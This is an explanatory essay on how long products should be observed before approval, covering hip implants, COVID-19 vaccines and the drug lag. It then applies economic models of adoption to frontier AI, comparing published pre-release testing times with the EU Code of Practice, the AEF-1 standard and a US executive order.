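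Sicker patients cannot explain this result, because people who need a new hip are not usually close to death, and those who received all-metal joints were often younger and fitter than average. More active patients do wear out any joint faster, but not by enough to explain a difference this large. There was also little reason to hurry, since surgeons already had conventional hips with a good record. In 2016 the FDA began requiring manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness through its full approval procedure.

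### Two months for the COVID-19 vaccines

The FDA chose a shorter minimum for COVID-19 vaccines and published its reasons. It generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up before it licenses a vaccine. In October 2020 it said it would consider emergency authorisation after a median of two months of follow-up from the last dose.

The two-month follow-up requirement was a median, so at least half of the vaccinated people in a trial had to be followed for at least two months, while the rest could be followed for less. The FDA also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). A trial with no severe cases could not show whether the vaccine prevented them.

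The FDA had some reason to be strict, because a vaccine goes to millions of healthy people, who have less to gain from it than a dying patient has from a cancer drug. In *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the agency asked for at least one large, well-designed trial with "clear and compelling" results, although emergency law requires only a reasonable belief that a product may be effective.

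Two FDA vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), explained the two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harms plausibly linked to vaccines generally start within six weeks of the injection, so two months leave time for them to begin and for doctors to examine them. The officials also wanted to know whether protection would last. Some early antibodies peak within two to four weeks, so a trial that ended then might make a vaccine look excellent even if its protection soon faded. They accepted that one could argue for a longer period, since some of the vaccines used technology that no licensed vaccine had used before. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of data on effectiveness.

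Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, named the conditions that worried him, including Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. He said the FDA normally prefers safety data on at least 3,000 people, as Mezher (2020) reports in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*. If none of 3,000 people develops a condition, the upper bound on its rate is one in 1,000 by the rule of three. Marks called the plan "not perfect" and said monitoring would continue after authorisation.

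The two-month minimum also made it unlikely that any vaccine could be ready before the presidential election on 3 November. News outlets reported that the White House had blocked the stricter guidance, and the FDA first disclosed some of its advice in briefing papers for an advisory meeting, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Officials who spoke to KUNC denied that anyone had blocked the guidance. The FDA published it in full on 6 October.

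The trials were far larger than those for most medicines. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,500 people and Moderna about 30,400, and in each trial half received the vaccine. Both vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases during the first months. The FDA authorised them in December 2020. It fully approved Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021, with about six months of follow-up, so the shorter minimum let Americans use it about eight months earlier. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that vaccination prevented about 235,000 deaths among American adults by the end of September 2021. This estimate depends on assumptions about how the virus would have spread without vaccines, but even a much lower number would be very large compared with the known harms.

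The most prominent of those harms for these two vaccines was myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle. Doctors in Israel noticed cases among young men in early 2021, and the FDA added a warning in June. In American reports up to August 2021, the rate was highest in boys aged 16 and 17, at about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine. Most patients were hospitalized, and most had recovered from their symptoms by the time they left.

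The symptoms typically began about two days after the injection, so even two weeks of follow-up would have been long enough, and the trials had two months. They missed the problem because it was rare and mainly affected young men, who were a small share of the participants. Even if all of the roughly 21,700 people who received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial had been boys of 16 and 17, the researchers would have expected only two or three cases. They would have needed about 28,000 vaccinated boys to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

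Six months of follow-up would have delayed the vaccines without revealing the myocarditis. Monitoring after authorisation found it within about half a year, largely because so many people were vaccinated. Some countries then stopped offering Moderna's vaccine to young men, who seemed to have a higher rate of it, but continued to offer the vaccine to everyone else.

The FDA could accept two months because it had decades of evidence on when vaccine injuries begin. Merck had no comparable evidence for rofecoxib, and DePuy had not followed patients with its new hip long enough to know when the joint would fail. The FDA was also fortunate that injuries from the new vaccines began about as soon after vaccination as injuries from older ones. It could not be sure of this in October 2020, which is why Krause and Gruber took the case for a longer period seriously.

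Early authorisation also limited the evidence researchers could collect later. The FDA had asked the companies to keep their placebo groups going for as long as feasible. But once the vaccines were available, it was hard to justify leaving volunteers unprotected during a deadly winter. Within months, both companies had offered the vaccine to the people who had received a placebo, and most accepted. After that, researchers studying fading protection or harms that took longer to appear had to compare people who had chosen vaccination with people who had not, and those groups differ in age, health and caution.

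## Weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of error

When the FDA chose a two-month observation period for the COVID-19 vaccines, it was weighing deaths from the disease against the chance of missing a harm. The same comparison can give the best length for any observation period, if someone can roughly estimate both sides.

### The best length for a period

A regulator should keep observing a product as long as the harm it expects another month of observation to prevent exceeds the benefit people would lose by waiting. It should approve the product once the two are equal.

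Suppose a product has a 2% chance of a serious hidden harm, which would cost 1,000 units if the regulator approved it. Each month without the product costs 2 units in lost benefits. (A unit can be a life or a million dollars, provided that both sides use the same one.) If the harm exists, the chance that observers have found it by month T is

1 − e^(−T/3)

which comes to 28% after one month, 63% after three and 86% after six.

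The expected harm at the start is 2% of 1,000, or 20 units, and T months of observation avoid 20 × (1 − e^(−T/3)) of it. Further observation avoids harm at a rate of (20/3) × e^(−T/3) units a month. This rate starts at about 6.7 and falls to 2 when e^(−T/3) is 0.3, so the best period is 3 × ln(1/0.3), or about 3.6 months.

Over those 3.6 months the regulator avoids 14 units of expected harm and gives up 7.2 units of benefit, a net gain of 6.8. It still misses 30% of hidden harms, because waiting longer to find them would give up more benefit than the harm it would avoid. Stopping at three months or continuing to five would reduce the net gain only slightly, but observing for a full year would produce a net loss of 4.4 units, which is worse than not observing the product at all.

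| Change to the example | Best period |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.6 months |
| The harm costs 10,000 units, because nobody can withdraw the product | 10.5 months |
| The harm costs 300 units, because the regulator can withdraw the product quickly | None |
| The lost benefit is 4 units a month | 1.5 months |
| The lost benefit is 7 units a month | None |
| Detection is half as fast (T/6 in place of T/3) | 3.1 months |

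A harm that costs ten times as much justifies a period only about three times as long, so a regulator that misjudges the probability or cost of the harm by a factor of two will be wrong by only about two months. In the last row, slower detection shortens the best period because each month of waiting reveals less but costs the same.

The rule assumes that observers learn less each month than the month before, which is false for a harm with a long latency. Suppose the harm can't appear until month 18 and observers then find it at the original pace. They would learn nothing in the first month, so a regulator that looked only one month ahead would approve at once. That would be right with the original numbers, because 18 months of waiting cost 36 units and the expected harm is only 20. But if the harm would cost 5,000 units, the best period is about 26 months, and approving at once would be a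 bad mistake. For harms like those of the metal-on-metal hips, a regulator has to compare whole observation periods instead of looking one month ahead.

### The American drug lag

Economists have tried to measure the benefit people lose while they wait, mostly by studying a 1962 US drug law. Until then, the FDA had at most 180 days to reject a new drug as unsafe. The law removed that deadline, gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people, and required proof that a drug worked. Congress passed it partly because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old rules.

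Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To test whether the 1962 drug law caused the fall, he fitted a model to the years before it, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. Britain, which had no such law, provided a second check. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

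Peltzman concluded that most of the new drugs the law kept off the market would have been useful, and that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases, even after subtracting the money they no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) notes that drugs the American Medical Association considered ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it.

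According to the libertarian magazine Reason, Peltzman also estimated the effects of two more years of testing. Delaying a typical breakthrough, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion, while preventing a typical disaster, such as thalidomide, would save about $100 million. He thought the breakthrough was at least as likely as the disaster. The comparison depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a disaster that killed or disabled thousands of babies.

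By the mid-1970s, critics of the FDA were calling the slowdown in drug development a "drug lag". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, developing a drug had once taken a couple of years, but by 1976 it took most of a decade and cost 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

There are good reasons to doubt that the law caused all of this. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model explains that earlier fall by changes in demand, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data. He also counts a minor variant of an old drug the same as a cure. And because the law changed several things at once, its total cost can't be used to estimate the cost of a longer observation period alone. Most of the burden probably came from having to prove effectiveness.

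The heart drug practolol illustrates both sides of the dispute. William Wardell, the pharmacologist who did most to publicise the drug lag, estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year if the FDA allowed it. British doctors had prescribed it since 1970, but in the mid-1970s they discovered that long-term use could damage patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew the tablets. Waiting spared Americans these harms, but it also delayed their access to other drugs of the same type, which turned out to be safe and saved many lives.

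The lag has since largely disappeared. After drug companies began paying for faster reviews in 1992, the FDA came to approve most new drugs before its European and Canadian counterparts did.

### AIDS and the demand for access

Many people with AIDS in the 1980s knew which drugs they were waiting for, unlike most patients harmed by a delay. They followed the trials, and some bought unapproved drugs through clubs that imported them. Mulligan argues that any estimate of the harm from delay should include such substitution, because people who can't get a promising treatment may take a worse, untested one.

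The FDA could move quickly when the evidence was clear. In September 1986, researchers stopped a trial of the drug AZT in 282 patients because 19 people on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. Most of the patients had not completed the planned 24 weeks. The FDA approved AZT six months later. Activists wanted the same urgency for other drugs, and in October 1988 more than 1,000 of them protested at the agency's headquarters. Their campaign helped bring about accelerated approval in 1992.

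For the patients in that trial, the optimal-period rule clearly favoured approval, since every further month of observation would have led to several more deaths in the placebo group alone. For people who had the virus but were still healthy, it favoured longer observation. Doctors hoped that early treatment would help them too, and some short trials suggested it did. But the Concorde trial followed 1,749 such people for about three years and found that those who started AZT immediately lived no longer than those who waited until they were ill.

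Some activists also came to worry about approving drugs on too little evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of the protest movement, asked the FDA not to grant accelerated approval to a new HIV drug, saquinavir, without a much larger trial. Patients who had gained access to several drugs still had no reliable way to tell which worked. The FDA approved saquinavir in 1995.

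### Different diseases, different error rates

If the harm from waiting depends on the disease, the amount of evidence a regulator requires should too. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, whether the patients have high blood pressure or terminal cancer. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the error rate that would do patients the least expected harm. The optimal rate was 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the convention, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

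*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), assigns a loss to each kind of error and to delay. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which the model counts as a loss of 0.07 per patient on a scale where death is 1. Rejecting a drug that works leaves patients with the disease, so the loss per patient equals the severity of the disease. Every 1,000 patients added to each half of the trial delay the decision, which the model counts as a loss of 4% of what society would lose by never approving an effective drug.

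| Disease | Severity (0 to 1) | Best error rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The best error rate for HIV/AIDS is close to the conventional 2.5% because the model uses American data from 2010, when effective treatment already existed. With data from 1986, the disease's severity would have been far higher, and so would the best error rate.

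Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half the drugs entering such trials work. On that assumption, about 22% of the drugs approved for pancreatic cancer would be useless. If only one in ten worked and the regulator kept the same error rate, about 72% of approved drugs would be useless, so the best error rate would be lower. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that every drug has the same side effects. These weaknesses affect the exact percentages more than the case for letting the error rate differ by disease.

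The FDA has been cautious about prior evidence. Its draft guidance on Bayesian trials still requires controlling this error rate when the prior is noninformative, according to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026).

### The value of keeping the choice open

Delaying approval of a product can be the better choice even when approving it today looks worthwhile. Suppose it would be in use for ten years, with a 90% chance that it is safe and brings 10 units of benefit a year, and a 10% chance that it does 50 units of harm a year. If the regulator approves it now and can never withdraw it, the expected value is 90% of 100 minus 10% of 500, or 40 units.

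Now suppose that a year of research would show whether the product is safe. A regulator that waits loses the first year's benefit but approves the product only if it is safe, so the expected value of waiting is 90% of 90 units, or 81. Economists call the extra 41 units option value. They developed the idea in the 1970s for irreversible decisions, such as whether to dam a valley.

Waiting is the better choice here because the approval is permanent and the year of waiting produces information. If the regulator could withdraw the product after a year, a harmful product would cause a total loss of only 50 units. Approving now would then be worth 85 units, slightly more than waiting. If the year produced no information, the regulator would face the same gamble with nine years left instead of ten, and waiting would be worth only 36 units.

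A reliable way to withdraw a product can therefore replace some of the waiting. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open. Delaying a release keeps options open, and so does making it reversible.

The example also assumes that researchers can detect every harm before anyone uses a product, but some harms become known only through use. The myocarditis from COVID-19 vaccines became known only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms of AI that are hard to assess before it is on the market. If only use can reveal a harm, keeping the product off the market delays both the discovery of the harm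 and the product's benefits.

### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society learns about this risk only by waiting. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever happen, and the chance falls at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology.

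One numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Half the sectors using the technology can't abandon it after a disaster, and the damage in each is between one and five times what the sector produces. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to start with the least dangerous sectors and take about 40 years to reach full adoption.

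That figure applies if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a technology's capacity for damage grows along with its usefulness. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay at the start gives up a smaller share of the total. The result reverses in sectors where even a disaster would do less damage than the technology's output is worth.

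In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government can correct this by taxing each sector separately. If it can't, it can at least bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Such a waiting period is enough here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the information arrives regardless of adoption. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they accept that faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse, and that early adoption might help people learn.

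Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model in which adopting AI can reveal its harms. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of finding the harm regardless of adoption.

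The table applies his model to a case where AI brings 1 unit of benefit per period and does 4 units of damage if it is harmful. A unit in the second period counts as 0.9 units in the first, and a lab has an even chance of finding the harm. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%.

| How people learn, and whether they can reverse adoption | Best first-period adoption if the chance of harm is 20% | If it is 26% |
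|---|---|---|
| They can't learn | 100% | 0% |
| Through use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Through use, irreversible | 69% | 47% |
| In a lab, reversible | 100% | 0% |
| In a lab, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

At a 26% chance of harm, society should expect to lose slightly from adopting AI in the first period. If society learns through use and can reverse course, it should still adopt AI fully, because it will then know whether to continue. This holds up to about a 39% chance of harm. If adoption is irreversible, learning through use makes an optimist more careful and a pessimist less so. Delay is clearly best when adoption is irreversible and a lab can find the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume something close to these conditions.

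Gans's case for rapid adoption assumes that doubling adoption doubles the chance of discovering a harm, which is wrong for many harms. A one-in-1,000 harm will probably appear among the first 3,000 users, who may be a tiny fraction of the eventual total. Wide adoption is necessary mainly for discovering harms that depend on how many people use the technology, such as students losing motivation because the whole class has AI write its essays. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, which fits the evidence better than full adoption does.

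Gans's model also limits the harm a technology can do. In the reversible case, a harmful technology does damage for one period and then people stop using it. Gans mostly has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he distinguishes from the catastrophic risks that people associate with more advanced AI. If a harm were so severe that society could not recover from the first period, discovering it through use would not help.

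Later work has combined the two kinds of learning and looked at other tools. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm works better than restricting them beforehand in many scenarios, though the best approach depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits. Liability is a weak deterrent if the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

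*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a model in which people learn about a technology both by using it more widely and as time passes. The model also allows for a side effect that appears only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology. The company in the model may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. Once the company has scaled up the technology, nobody can scale it back.

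They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and raising the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given only what it knows. A company can't exceed the cap, but it can choose to go slower. That choice is good for society too, because even a company that takes harm too lightly has seen a reason to wait.

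The proof supports widening access in steps rather than imposing a fixed delay followed by unlimited release, but it does not determine how large the steps should be. A regulator would need to estimate the possible harm and benefit, and how quickly evidence arrives, to set their size. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about these estimates for AI. Neither their model nor Gans's includes competition between AI developers, which could make any delay harder to maintain.

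## How long frontier AI models are tested before release

Competition seems to have shortened OpenAI's testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, while some testers of the more capable o3 had only days. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved also described the newer tests as less thorough.

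OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads the company's safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That answer is reasonable for existing tests, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but somebody still has to write a test for an ability that no earlier model had.

The Financial Times also reported a complaint that automation doesn't address. Testers can fine-tune a model (train it further on specialist data) and then test it again to find out how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to the newspaper.

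### Published testing times

Developers and evaluators have published enough figures to check the newspaper's comparison, at least roughly. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Because miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked only some of the results, a few details may be wrong.

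METR and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did most of the outside testing in the table. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Red-teamers are testers who try to make a model misbehave.

| Model | Release | Whose testing | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
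| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's programme | Six months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testers | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's programme, with recruited red-teamers | About two and a half months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
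| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The six months for GPT-4 are not comparable with the three days for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before release, so six months is roughly the length of the whole programme. Nobody has published how long any one tester had the model. The three days are how long one institute had access to Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's own staff may have tested it for far longer.

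METR's time with OpenAI's models is a fairer comparison because the tester and developer stay the same. It rose from about a week in 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Five models are too few to establish a trend. miclchen warns that many other models had outside testing of unpublished length, so the table may not represent the industry.

GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented outside access of the recent models. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the 7 August release, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. Microsoft's red team also tested GPT-5 for several weeks with more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is hardly an outsider because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

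Apollo, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. No rule makes an outside evaluator's finding a condition of release, so an AI developer can go ahead without one, whereas a drug company whose trial ended without a result would have little to put in its application.

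### What the days leave out

A week of access may include much less than a week of testing. CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5, for example, included at least two or three days of red-teaming. The published figures do not include the hours the model ran or the number of tasks it attempted, so nobody can calculate exposure from them.

Evaluators often test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. GPT-4's outside evaluator was ARC, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes OpenAI's statement that ARC did not have the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Those improvements were relevant to some of the limits ARC had found in earlier versions. In 2025, a former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of finished models was bad practice. OpenAI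 maintained that the two were almost identical, but by its own account this had not been true of GPT-4.

Evaluators can get more time without delaying release only if they start earlier, on a less finished model. An AI rule could follow the European guidance on flight tests by letting evaluators begin on a checkpoint but reserving some testing days for the final weights.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that with three weeks or less, evaluators can try basic prompts and run public benchmarks, which often reveals only the obvious problems. In that time, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build software that helps the model carry out long tasks, or repeat tests that failed. They may therefore miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one because they have no time to rerun a suspicious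 result.

Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of evaluators stays constant, so longer access always means more hours of expert work. Their argument therefore supports more hours of work at least as much as more calendar time. A larger team could do some of the work in parallel and write many of its tests before the model arrived. But it could not prepare tests for behaviour that nobody had yet seen, and it would still have to debug each test before relying on the result. More staff would probably shorten the necessary period, but not to three days.

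Better access can also save time. Evaluators with "black-box" access can only send the model prompts and read its outputs, so they must sample many answers to estimate how often it does something. If they can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they can estimate some of those frequencies more directly. Charnock and colleagues note that sharing these probabilities increases the risk of leaks, since a skilled evaluator might use them to work out details of the model's design. They think developers can manage that risk with technical and legal safeguards that other industries already use.

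### Twenty business days in the European Union

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes at least 20 business days of testing as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, and systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as threats to public health or security.

The Code is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs, but signatories can point to the Code as evidence of compliance, while others must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

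The Code describes twenty days as "appropriate" in "most" cases, though Charnock and colleagues write at one point that it "requires" them. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and "most" permits exceptions. A signatory could allow ten days and argue that they were enough for a particular test.

The twenty days are for evaluators to design, debug and run their tests. This makes them mainly a review period, though evaluators will also observe new behaviour during it. The sentence about twenty days doesn't connect the number to how long any harm takes to appear.

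Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They are exempt if the model is already known to be about as safe as a comparable one, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can do this work and developers may want them at the same time.

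Before release, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and its internal and external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office does not approve the model, and the company does not have to wait for officials to read the report.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no minimum testing period, so the Commission could not fine a company merely for stopping testing after 19 days, and would have to show that the evaluation was inadequate.

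The Code does make that easier to investigate. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also be able to justify the practices they chose, so officials could ask a company why it thought three days were enough.

The Code's deadlines for reporting harm are much firmer. Barring exceptional circumstances, a signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

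Few of the outside evaluations in the table come close to twenty business days. METR's came closest. It received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before release, but its preliminary results came on the 17th of those days. SecureBio had six business days with GPT-5.5, and AISI had three with Opus 4.6. The developers may still have complied with the Code, because their own teams may have spent longer on the same risks. All of these evaluations took place before the Commission could enforce anything.

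### What evaluators ask for

Outside evaluators have published a standard, AEF-1, with the same number. According to AEF-1, evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess "substantially novel systems". The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's notice for the forum's launch event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest.

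AEF-1's provision is narrower than the European one. It applies the twenty days to new kinds of system, so evaluators might accept less for a minor update, and its "often" is weaker than the Code's "most". The two figures are probably not independent, because AEF-1 appeared a few months after the Code and its drafters may well have started from the European figure. They know better than most how long evaluations take, but they also benefit from more access.

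AEF-1 covers more than time. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess what the evaluators are supposed to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) uses it to assess public evaluation projects, including several in Africa, but acknowledges that it fits some of them imperfectly because its drafters had developers' own systems in mind.

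The standard is not binding, and evaluators have little power to insist on it. They usually get access because a developer invites or pays them, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out, so outside evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies. If an evaluator refuses to start without twenty days, the developer may choose a less demanding one. If every evaluator in the network refused, they would be harder to replace, but the developer could still release the model without outside evaluation unless a law or its own commitments prevented it.

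### Laws that require reports instead of days

American states have so far focused on making developers publish what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The law sets no minimum testing time, so a developer could comply with an honest report on two days of tests.

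New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident but sets no minimum testing period before release.

ARI, an American advocacy group, argues more broadly that no such law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. A minimum testing period would not by itself meet this objection, since a developer could spend twenty days on poor tests.

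China's rules come closer to an evidence condition. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, calls for testing the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, with a pass mark of 90% acceptable answers. The standard defines the amount of testing by the number of questions, and a fast model could answer 1,000 within an hour. The questions mostly concern forbidden content, so a good score would reveal little about whether the model could, for instance, break into a computer network.

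### The American thirty days

The executive order of 2 June 2026 is the main American measure that specifies a number of days for access to models before release. President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but delayed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

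An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days, while the industry preferred 14. The 30-day period therefore looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the postponed draft as nearly identical to the final text, whereas Mitchell calls the final order scaled back. Both descriptions would be fair if the most important change was to the length of this period.

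Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American and European periods are almost the same length. But twenty business days is normally the minimum in Europe, while thirty days is the maximum in the American scheme, which developers can decline to join.

The order covers a narrower range of dangers than the European Code. Its test for covered models measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was unusually good at helping people design a biological virus but ordinary at hacking.

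Much of the benefit may come from what other people do before the model is widely available. The text in the Federal Register directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, to find software weaknesses and distribute repairs. It also directs the Homeland Security Department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If a new model can find flaws that attackers would exploit, even a short head start gives defenders a chance to fix some of them. The right length for that head start depends on how quickly a hospital, for example, can install repairs, which has little to do with how quickly evaluators can understand the model.

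The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The finished version was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it, so outsiders could not tell how the government would use the 30 days.

The stage most like an observation period comes after the thirty days, when a few trusted partners get the model before its wider release. If a utility's engineers spend several weeks using it to look for weaknesses in their own network, they may see behaviour that does not appear in benchmark tests. But the order sets no minimum length for this stage and does not require the partners to record what the model does.

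## What observation can and cannot show about an AI model

If a developer runs a thousand copies of an AI model day and night for 14 days, the length of Anthropic's waiting period, it collects 336,000 hours of operation, which would take a single copy about 38 years.

If the developer sees no failure in those 336,000 hours, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/336,000, or about nine failures per million hours. The model could therefore still fail up to about nine times an hour if customers later ran a million copies at once. That rate would be excellent if the failures were wrong dates, but disastrous if they were break-ins to hospital networks. To lower the bound to one failure a day across the million copies, the developer would have to run about 214,000 copies for the 14 days without a failure.

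### Copies of one model share its faults

Even nine failures an hour is optimistic, because the calculation counts every hour as independent evidence although all the copies have the same weights. Suppose the 336,000 hours consist of 1,000 different one-hour tasks, each repeated 336 times. If the model either always fails at a given task or never does, the repeats add no evidence. The developer then has only 1,000 independent observations, and the upper bound is three failures per 1,000 tasks. At that rate, a million copies that each start a new task every hour could fail 3,000 times an hour. In practice, a model's answers vary somewhat between attempts, so the repeats add some evidence, and the right upper bound lies between nine and 3,000 failures an hour.

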